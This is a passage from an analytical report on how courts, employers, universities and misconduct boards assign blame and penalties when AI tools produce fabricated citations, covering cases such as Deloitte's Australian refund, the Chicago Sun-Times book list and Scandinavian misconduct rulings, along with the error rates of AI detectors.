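Clients can lose more than anyone when a court punishes their lawyer. In *Prososki v. Regan*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided in March 2026, a man appealed against the terms of his divorce. His lawyer's brief contained 57 defective citations, according to Legal AI Governance, a website that tracks state rules. The court struck the brief, refused to let the lawyer replace it, and dismissed the appeal. The lawyer lost his licence to practise, at least temporarily, in April. To recover anything by suing the lawyer, the client would normally have to show that he would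 have won the appeal. In the murder case nine months later, the same court removed only the affected arguments and decided the rest of the appeal, which was much fairer to a defendant who had not written the brief.

The size of a fine can be a poor guide to the harm an error causes. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a California class action in which the lawyer for the class was fined $250 for fabricated case law. The judge also found that he could not adequately represent the class, which delayed the settlement for its members.

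### From a warning to suspension

Most fines are modest. Kearney put the routine range at $1,000 to $10,000, and Robinson found penalties from $500 to $31,000. Oregon's Court of Appeals has a schedule of fines that starts at $500 per fabricated citation, and used it to set a $2,000 sanction in December 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*.

The large sums usually include the other side's costs. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York, who had already ended the case as a sanction, ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. AI Productivity, a technology site, reports that a federal court in Oregon ordered $109,700 in sanctions and costs. Such awards are rare. UIC Law Library counted more than 225 cases of this kind in federal courts in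 the first quarter of 2026, and just four of them produced over $225,000 in fees.

A lawyer can also lose the right to practise. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four cases that did not exist. When a federal judge ordered her to produce them, she filed 1,395 pages of other case law, and she admitted using AI only when the judge asked her directly at a hearing. The judge fined her $7,500, which she had not begun to pay by March. The suspension also covered neglect of other clients, including a couple who had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). It is therefore weak evidence of how severely a court would punish a lawyer with an otherwise clean record for citing four fake cases.

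### Does prompt admission help?

Promptly admitting an AI error probably reduces a lawyer's punishment. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American decisions about lawyers from Charlotin's database. Serious consequences were much less common when the lawyer promptly admitted the error, and much more common when the lawyer misled the court, blamed others or made further errors after receiving notice. But nearly every error that mattered to the case brought a serious consequence.

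These are associations, and lawyers with smaller errors may find it easier to confess. *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a patent case in Delaware, shows the problem. The plaintiff's lawyer used an AI tool called Strongsuit to draft a brief and overlooked a one-page section that contradicted his side's position. When he noticed, he told the other side, and both sides told the court. In August 2026 Judge Choe-Groves declined to sanction him but warned him about future mistakes. She praised his candour, but she also distinguished his case from those with invented decisions. The other side had still spent time answering arguments that he then withdrew.

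*Lexos* allows a better comparison, because one judge penalized several lawyers over the same brief. Local counsel accepted that he should have checked the citations and had to pay $1,000. The two senior lawyers who denied fault had to pay three times as much. But local counsel had read the brief and the senior lawyers had not, so part of the difference reflects their conduct before anyone noticed the error. The drafter confessed and tried to correct the brief eight days after his opponent listed the errors, and still received the heaviest penalty.

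Lighter penalties for lawyers who admit their errors are sensible policy, even if the reduction is small. Without them, a lawyer who finds an invented case in a brief already on file has a strong reason to keep quiet. But judges reward admitting the error, and no judge in these decisions gave credit just for stating in advance that AI had helped.

### Whom courts catch

Most of the people in Charlotin's database are not lawyers. American Legal Blogger, apparently using his data, lists 1,598 court proceedings worldwide as of 9 June 2026, 496 of them involving licensed lawyers. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis of the American entries up to October 2025, found 160 cases involving people who represented themselves and 114 involving lawyers.

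People without lawyers have worse tools for checking citations, because they can rarely afford commercial databases and many use whichever chatbot is free. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive default models of free ChatGPT on the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The share of invented or mismatched cases fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Models released since then may do better, but a self-represented person who kept using free ChatGPT in the same way would have faced a higher risk of false citations in late 2025 than in mid-2024. The later models in the test also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

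A court can't suspend a litigant who has no law licence, so the penalty tends to fall on the case itself. In one of the earliest entries in Charlotin's database, from June 2023, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and awarded fees and costs to the other side.

Pfefferkorn found that solo practices made up 50% of the 129 firms and offices involved, and firms of two to 25 lawyers another 40%. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, AI tools from Westlaw in six and AI tools from Lexis in three, so paying for a specialist product does not guarantee error-free work.

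These percentages mean little unless we know how many lawyers work in firms of each size. According to the American Bar Foundation, about half of American lawyers in private practice worked alone in 2005, around a quarter worked in firms of two to 20, and one in six worked in firms of more than 100. If that still roughly holds, solo lawyers appear about in proportion to their numbers, small firms are over-represented, and large firms, with 5% of the incidents, are strongly under-represented. Large firms have staff to check citations, but many of their lawyers also do no court work. Large firms may also be better placed to fix errors quietly, which would keep those errors out of Charlotin's count, since it includes only cases in which a court or tribunal addressed the AI use in more than a passing reference.

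### Do the penalties deter?

The number of recorded cases has kept rising since sanctions became common. Charlotin's count rose from 1,455 on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 by 10 October. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports 2,203 cases in a public tracker, 1,264 of them from 2026. UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases in 2025, and more than 60% of that number in the first quarter of 2026. Some judges have concluded that light penalties don't work. According to Liu and colleagues, one wrote in 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

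The totals can't support that conclusion, because they depend on how many people use AI and how many errors courts notice, as well as how careful people are. Suppose, hypothetically, that in one year 10% of briefs are AI-assisted, 2% of those contain an invented case, and courts catch 10% of the briefs with invented cases. Two years later, 50% of briefs are AI-assisted, 1% of those contain an invented case, and courts catch 20%. Recorded cases would rise fivefold even though AI users had halved their error rate. In reality, AI use has grown, and judges, opponents and checking software now look for fakes that few people would have suspected in 2022.

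The pace of new entries may also have stopped rising. The June figure, if it came from Charlotin, implies about six new entries a day from mid-May to 9 June and just under five a day from then to October. It is too early to call this a plateau, because courts are quieter in summer and the date of an entry is not the date of the decision.

Repeat offenders give a more direct test of deterrence, since they know the penalty from experience. A federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $2,500 for AI-generated citations in 2025 and $5,000 for a second offence in April 2026, according to Law360's *Pa. Atty Sanctioned Over Bogus Citations* (2026). Pfefferkorn found only five lawyers implicated in more than one case, which suggests that most lawyers caught once do not repeat the error. But she had little more than two years of data, most of it recent, and some of the repeats may have come before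 the first sanction. There is also no comparison group of lawyers who made the same error and escaped punishment.

Penalties can deter other people only if they know about them. All five lawyers in *Lexos* said they had not known about the risk, two years after *Mata* made news around the world. They had an interest in saying so, but a busy patent lawyer could plausibly have read little about chatbots. Pfefferkorn suggests that every court might have to make lawyers declare that they understand the tools can make mistakes, and expects some to sign and then cite a fabricated case anyway.

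### What a rate per filing would need

Measuring deterrence properly requires the share of filings that contain fabricated authorities, including those nobody has noticed. Yin's audit of scientific papers offers a model. A court version would have four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of briefs from court dockets for each year since about 2019, separating lawyers from people who represent themselves.
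2. Look up every cited case in a complete database, and have a person check each one that the software can't match.
3. Subtract the error rate in the older briefs, since people mistyped citations long before ChatGPT.
4. Estimate how many briefs in each year were AI-assisted, so that growing use doesn't look like growing carelessness.

No one seems to have published such a rate. The nearest substitute is a very rough floor of one recorded case for about every 1,700 civil cases pending in federal courts. This compares the 367 recorded federal cases with the 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, a figure that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson cite in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* But a single lawsuit can contain dozens of filings, some of the 367 may not have been civil cases, and the count leaves out errors that courts missed.

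A study of whether punishment deters these errors would be large but feasible. If one brief in 200 contained an invented case, researchers would need about 9,400 briefs from each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to one in 400. Better models could also cause such a fall. To isolate the effect of punishment, researchers could compare courts that fine lawyers heavily with courts that mostly warn them, before and after the first well-publicised sanction in each.

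Courts could also make detection more certain. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded from decades of research on crime that certainty of detection generally deters more than severity of punishment. A lawyer who saves $600 of time by not checking a brief, for example, has a financial reason to check only if the chance of a $3,000 fine exceeds one in five. Possible damage to a reputation or licence lowers that threshold, but mainly for lawyers who think anyone will notice the errors.

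Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen citations when people file. They report that in tests on excerpts from real briefs with planted errors, GPT-5 with search tools found every nonexistent case and 84% of all errors. Judging by its overall score, only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, though a few of the apparent false alarms were real typing errors in the original briefs. A clerk would therefore have to check the warnings, unless the court screened only for nonexistent cases, which are the easiest errors to confirm. That narrower screen would have caught at most two of the eleven problems in the *Lexos* brief.

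## Whom employers and universities blame for AI errors

Judges usually give public reasons when they punish a lawyer for an AI error. Employers mostly handle such errors in private, and universities publish only some of their findings. The employer and university cases that are public are therefore a small and unrepresentative sample, but each shows who found the error, who lost something, and sometimes what changed afterwards.

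### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The contract was worth about A$440,000 (CFO Dive). Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, said he alerted the media to errors in the final report (Fortune, 2025).

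The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released its correspondence with Deloitte under freedom of information law. On 22 August 2025, a journalist had sent the department a list of problems with Deloitte's report. The report cited two nonexistent books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. It also got the title of a real article by Terry Carney wrong. According to the journalist, the report used that article to support design principles for software, although Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on benefits.

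Deloitte's client, Australia's employment department, had agreed that Deloitte could use certain AI tools to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had not told it about another use of AI. On 2 September Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, objected that Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed citations without telling her department that AI was the cause.

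Rishniw demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, because the payment depended on a report of professional quality and Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The policy did not prevent the errors, but Deloitte's failure to follow it gave the client another reason to ask for its money. As sceptics of disclosure would expect, the rule was used to assign blame, though to the firm and not to whoever had used the tool.

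After a review overseen by its chief risk officer, Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary and insisted that its findings stood. It also added a description of AI use to the report's methodology. Deloitte said this covered the code analysis the client had approved. In its letter, Deloitte did not mention adding a description of the AI use that had probably caused the errors.

The department blacked out the names of Deloitte's staff before releasing the letters, so outsiders can't tell who used the tool or whether Deloitte disciplined anyone. If the consulting firm in the invented case refunded the same share of its $100,000 fee, the health authority would get back about $22,000 after spending $1 million on clinics, and outsiders would find it just as hard to learn what happened to the analyst.

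KPMG had a similar embarrassment in June 2026, when Hale reported AI errors in one of the firm's own publications (*A major KPMG report on AI…*, 2026). Consultancies typically publish such reports to advertise their expertise. If nobody commissioned this one, nobody could ask for a refund, and the harm to KPMG would be mainly to its reputation. The firm could hardly claim it didn't know the risk, since its own survey with the University of Melbourne had found that many employees don't check AI output.

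### Government reports without authors

Governments face much less pressure to say who was responsible, because official reports often carry no author's name. In May 2025 a commission chaired by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, published the *Make America Healthy Again* report on childhood disease. Journalists at the news site NOTUS found that seven studies it cited did not seem to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, said she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the report credited to her.

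The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the report with a corrected version. Some links in the original contained a marker that ChatGPT adds to citations, but officials did not say whether anyone had used AI. They did not publicly blame any individual, and no one is publicly known to have lost a job over the errors.

South Africa responded more drastically by withdrawing its AI policy over fake AI-generated sources, according to a headline that Retraction Watch lists. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) counts five occasions on which AI errors embarrassed governments. Withdrawing a whole policy takes time and damages a government's credibility, but it makes officials ask whether the conclusions rested on the fake sources, instead of just finding new sources for conclusions they have already published.

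### A freelance writer in Chicago

Newspapers name their writers. On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited them to real novelists, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. Readers spotted the fakes and posted photographs of the page online.

The newspaper got the supplement from King Features, a Hearst-owned company that sells material to many newspapers. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran it. Marco Buscaglia, the freelance writer who had compiled the list, told the news site 404 Media that he had used AI and failed to check the results. King Features said he had broken its AI policy, and it stopped working with him.

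Editors at two companies could have caught the error. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom did not review such supplements because it assumed the supplier had done so, much as the co-author in the invented case assumed that the analyst had checked the references. No editor at either company is publicly known to have lost a job. The newspaper removed the supplement from its digital edition, did not charge subscribers for that day's paper, and said its editorial standards would now apply to material it bought from suppliers.

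Buscaglia deserved much of the blame and accepted it. But he was the easiest person to punish, because King Features only had to stop giving him work. Firing an editor would have meant admitting that the company's own checks had failed. Dropping only the writer leaves the next writer's work just as unchecked, but the *Sun-Times* at least changed the practice that had let the list through.

### A student and a professor in Hong Kong

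On 17 October 2025, *China Population and Development Studies* published an article on forty years of falling fertility in Hong Kong. The first author was Bai Yiming, a PhD student at the University of Hong Kong, and the corresponding author was Paul Yip, a professor and associate dean there. At least 20 of the article's 61 references appeared not to exist, and the problem first surfaced on social media, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025).

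Yip apologised for both of them. VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found* summarises his account that the student had used AI to help with the references and had not verified them, and that he learned of this only after the allegations spread. A quick look at the list might still have alerted him, because one of the references that nobody could trace named Yip himself as a co-author, as The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation* reports. If he had looked up three references at random, he would have had about a 70% chance of finding a fake.

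The journal at first issued a notice that the errors did not affect the article's conclusions. On 17 December the university announced that AI had produced the nonexistent references and that the student had not disclosed this, according to RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025). Yip stepped down as associate dean and left his research committees. He also asked the journal to retract the article, which it did two days before the announcement. The student entered the university's disciplinary procedure, and the university promised to strengthen its compulsory AI training.

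The university blamed both authors. It faulted the student for concealing the AI references, while Yip lost posts that involved supervising other people's research. That division seems sensible, because a professor who did not notice a fake paper under his own name is a poor choice for overseeing colleagues' work. It is harder to say who lost more, because Yip's loss was public and immediate, but a disciplinary finding can do far more damage to someone who does not yet have a doctorate.

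### When an AI error counts as research misconduct

A university must meet a legal or regulatory standard to find a researcher guilty of misconduct. In the United States, the federal rules cover fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and exclude honest error. The university must show that the researcher, more likely than not, departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

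A researcher whose article contains a reference invented by a chatbot acted intentionally if they asked for a fake source to fill a gap, and knowingly if they noticed that the source did not exist and left it in. In most cases of unchecked AI output, the question is whether the researcher was reckless. The revised rules for research funded by the US Public Health Service, which apply from 2026, define recklessness as indifference to a known risk. A researcher who had no idea that chatbots invent references was careless but not reckless, while one who had just taken a course on the problem would struggle to claim ignorance. Compulsory training like Hong Kong's may prevent some errors, but it also makes it easier to find the people who still make them guilty of misconduct.

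The American rules also leave it unclear whether a fake reference counts as fabrication, which they define as making up "data or results". *AI in research* (2026), published by Frontiers, argues against treating every AI-related issue as misconduct. Two Scandinavian bodies have had to decide when such issues count as misconduct.

### Denmark finds gross negligence

A researcher is guilty of misconduct under Danish law only if they acted wilfully or with gross negligence, according to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science. Cases of lesser fault go back to the university. The national misconduct board, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, decided two AI cases in 2025 and summarises them in its *Årsberetning 2025* (2026).

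In the first case, 20 partners applied for a research grant, and their application's introduction contained eight fictitious references. An outside consultancy had used generative AI to write it. The board ruled that inventing references without disclosing it was fabrication, but it cleared the researchers because they had not written the passage and had reviewed the application as their institution's guidelines required. The complaint was against the researchers, so nobody was held responsible for the fake references. Hiring a consultant can evidently protect researchers in a way that using the chatbot themselves would not.

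In the second case, in May 2025, the board found misconduct. A researcher had submitted an article whose introduction contained ten AI-generated passages with fictitious references, including one to a work by a "John Doe". University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* identifies the researcher as Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen. The journal's editor noticed, and Bonde withdrew the manuscript before publication. He blamed personal pressure and stress, which the board does not normally accept as an excuse.

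Bonde disputes the ruling, and the board has refused a request to reopen the case. His lawyer argues that data are the things a researcher studies, such as measurements or historical sources, and that background references had no bearing on the findings (University Post). Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor whom Bonde asked for an opinion, largely agrees with this reading of the law. Thomas Riis, another law professor at Copenhagen, says legislators meant "data" to be interpreted broadly. The board also reasoned that an introduction influences the design of a study.

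Riis compares a reference from a chatbot to one from a colleague, which a researcher must also look up before using. The comparison is a good argument that Bonde was at fault, but it does not show how serious the fault was. A researcher who copied a bad citation from a colleague would rarely face a misconduct finding. The board's case for gross negligence is stronger because there were ten invented passages and because, in its words, AI's tendency to give false answers is a known problem.

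### Norway lets a professor and a student off

In Norway, a similar error led to the opposite result. In February 2025 a university library received a warning about an article by a PhD candidate and their supervising professor. Library and research support staff eventually found five references to nonexistent works in the article and one in another article by the pair. The university's ethics committee concluded that AI was clearly the likely cause and found both authors guilty of misconduct. Both appealed to the national commission that investigates research misconduct.

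The commission overturned both findings in March 2026. Granskingsutvalget's *Om mulig vitenskapelig uredelighet i forbindelse med fiktive referanser* (2026) treats made-up data as the core of fabrication and fake references in an introduction as a borderline case, where the outcome depends on how much the references matter. The authors had supplied real sources for four of the six references and removed the other two, and had to change only one word of the text. The commission concluded that this was closer to sloppiness than to invention. It would have counted the introduction as fabrication if its claims had no basis in real literature.

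This test makes sense, but a candidate can pass it by luck. A candidate who knew the field well enough to write accurate claims could find real sources for them afterwards, and so could one whose chatbot happened to summarise the field correctly. The commission could not establish how the errors arose. The candidate denied using AI, and the authors suggested revisions, translation and a language-editing firm as possible causes. The firm replied that it was careful about changing references and delivered its edits as tracked changes.

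The professor argued that academics don't check their co-authors' references, and pointed out that the university's own vice-rector for research had admitted never doing so. The commission rejected this defence. It held that a supervisor who is also a co-author has a stricter duty than someone who is only one or the other, and found the professor somewhat negligent. In its decision on the candidate, Granskingsutvalget also found negligence, and gave no weight to inexperience or a demanding second job because students learn to cite properly long before a doctorate.

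The commission found no systemic failure at the university but told it to train supervisors. That finding is a little generous to the university. If its head of research never checks co-authors' references, the professor was probably following local custom, which the university was better placed to change than any one professor.

### The case against Virginia Dignum, and a thesis in Lund

Sweden's national board has decided cases about both a professor and a doctoral researcher. The professor, Virginia Dignum, teaches responsible AI at Umeå University and wrote *The AI Paradox* (Princeton University Press). On 6 July 2026 the university received an anonymous report that the book contained AI-invented references and other signs of AI use, and it referred the case to the board, as Swedish rules require. Dignum denied that any references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing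 mistakes". The board dismissed the case, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

Swedish law, like Danish law, requires intent or gross negligence for a finding of misconduct. A dismissal therefore clears a researcher of misconduct but doesn't by itself establish whether a book's references are accurate. An anonymous accusation can do harm whatever the outcome, particularly to someone who works on the responsible use of AI. Referring the case to a national body gave Dignum some protection, because people outside her university decided it. They took about eleven weeks, while the Norwegian pair waited more than a year.

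The same board found misconduct in a Lund University doctoral thesis that contained 14 fabricated references. The researcher denied using AI and blamed stress and reference software. The citations in the text were correct and only the reference list contained errors, much as in the wildlife disease article. Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis* reports that the researcher kept the doctorate because the supervisor and the examining committee had already approved the thesis. The report doesn't mention anyone blaming the supervisor or the committee.

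The Lund researcher's error looks no worse than the Norwegian candidate's, except that it involved 14 fake references rather than six. Neighbouring countries with very similar standards have therefore treated similar errors quite differently. Riis expects the boundary to become clearer as decisions accumulate, as it has with plagiarism. Until then, researchers can't easily predict whether an invented reference will count as misconduct.

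### Staff and students

Researchers accused of misconduct usually get a written decision and a chance to appeal. The Norwegian candidate also had a lawyer. Students normally go through a faster internal process, and many universities can penalise them for unintentional plagiarism, whereas a misconduct finding against a researcher generally requires at least gross negligence or recklessness.

Uppsala University had no clear procedure when a professor wrote a partly AI-generated expert opinion for a colleague's application for a senior academic title. Esbjörn Larsson and Martin Karlberg told *Universitetsläraren*, a magazine for university staff, that the faculty board would not have found the inaccuracies if Karlberg had not pointed them out (*Expert opinion was partly AI-generated*, 2026). Karlberg thought a review body would have been better for the professor too. The faculty board is revising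 its guidelines to clarify the rules on AI.

A second case followed at Linköping University, where an applicant for a history professorship found false information about themselves in an expert's assessment (Universitetsläraren's *Another case of AI in expert opinion*). These errors could have lost someone a promotion or a job. A student who handed in an equally inaccurate essay would probably have faced an existing disciplinary process.

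### When a detector is the only evidence

Anyone could see that the references in the research cases did not exist, so investigators did not need an AI-text detector. The Danish, Norwegian and Swedish authorities could judge the error whether or not the author admitted using AI. Students, however, are often accused of submitting a chatbot-written essay that contains no obvious error, and the only evidence may be a percentage from a detector.

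The Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, the broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025. The university called these figures substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating them, and that it dismissed any case in which the only evidence came from an AI detector made by the plagiarism-software company Turnitin. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

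Dismissing such cases is the right rule, but it does not undo the harm of the accusation. ABC described a final-year nursing student who waited six months for her university to clear her. She was applying for graduate jobs at the time, and her transcript showed that her results were being withheld. Some students had to hand over notes or their internet search history to defend themselves.

Even an accurate AI detector can produce many false accusations. Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays, 100 of them used AI against the rules, and the detector flags 80 of those along with 1% of the honest students. Nine of the 89 flagged students are honest, so about one accused student in ten is innocent. If only 20 students had cheated, the same detector would flag 16 of them and about ten honest students, so nearly two in five of the accused would be innocent. A tutor who sees a score of 95% on one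 essay can't tell from it which of these cases applies.

Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, partly because the tool could wrongly flag students' work. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the previous year, and it calculated that the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them at the company's claimed error rate of 1%.

A student accused of sounding like a chatbot also has a harder defence than a researcher accused of inventing a reference, who can produce the article. The student can only offer drafts, notes or an oral examination, which work well for students who kept their drafts and badly for those who wrote everything in one night. A detector score can be a reason for a tutor to ask the student to explain their argument, and the explanation is much better evidence than the score.

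### Who bears the blame

The table compares the main cases. Loss here means a loss that the public record shows.

| Case | Who found the problem | AI use disclosed beforehand | Who lost something | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | An outside academic | Only for analysing code | The firm, A$97,587 | Corrected report that records the approved AI use |
| *Make America Healthy Again* report | Journalists | No | Nobody named | Corrected report |
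| *Chicago Sun-Times* | Readers | No | The freelance writer; the newspaper waived a day's charge | Editorial standards extended to bought-in material |
| University of Hong Kong | A social media user | No | The professor's administrative posts; the student faced discipline | More compulsory training |
| Bonde, Denmark | The journal's editor | No | The author, through a misconduct finding | National code now asks for disclosure of AI use |
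| Dignum, Sweden | Anonymous report | She denied fabrication | Nobody, since the board dismissed the case | No known change |

The new Danish code appeared in January 2026 as part of a general update, so the ruling may not have caused the change. The other changes mostly concern training, corrections and checks.

Blame for AI errors seems to fall on whoever is named on the work. When only an organisation is named, it pays or corrects the report, and its employees stay anonymous. When a person is named, that person answers for the error, while the editors, examiners or managers who let it through rarely do. The person blamed is not always the most junior. Bonde was an experienced professor, Yip lost senior posts, and the Norwegian commission held the professor to a stricter duty than an ordinary co-author. Institutions don't generally escape blame either, since Deloitte repaid part of its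 fee.

If the cover of the invented consulting report named the analyst, the analyst could end up in the same position as Buscaglia or Bai, while the supervisor who read the draft might never be mentioned.

### What the public record leaves out

The pattern comes only from cases that outsiders exposed, and outsiders tend to find large errors in public documents. There is no public record when a manager warns an analyst about one fake reference in a draft, or when a firm quietly decides not to renew a contract. Even public bodies release few details. Springer Nature retracted a book by a senior academic at the University of Limerick, and the university confirmed an investigation into how AI text came to be in it but said that it treats all such allegations in strict confidence, according to the Irish Examiner's *University of Limerick to investigate how AI text was part of book*.

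Confidentiality is reasonable because many accused people are innocent and a published name stays online. But it probably hides cases involving junior employees more than those involving senior ones. Reporters are more likely to notice a professor resigning as associate dean than an assistant being dismissed. The law clerk in *Lifetime Well* is one of the few junior employees known to have lost a job over AI errors, and her dismissal is public because a judge criticised her firm for it.

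Organisations could publish useful figures without naming anyone. The Danish board publishes anonymous summaries of all its decisions, which show that it found misconduct in two cases in 2025, one of which involved AI. Employers and universities could report how many AI errors they dealt with each year, the job grade of the person they disciplined, and whether they also disciplined the person responsible for checking the work.
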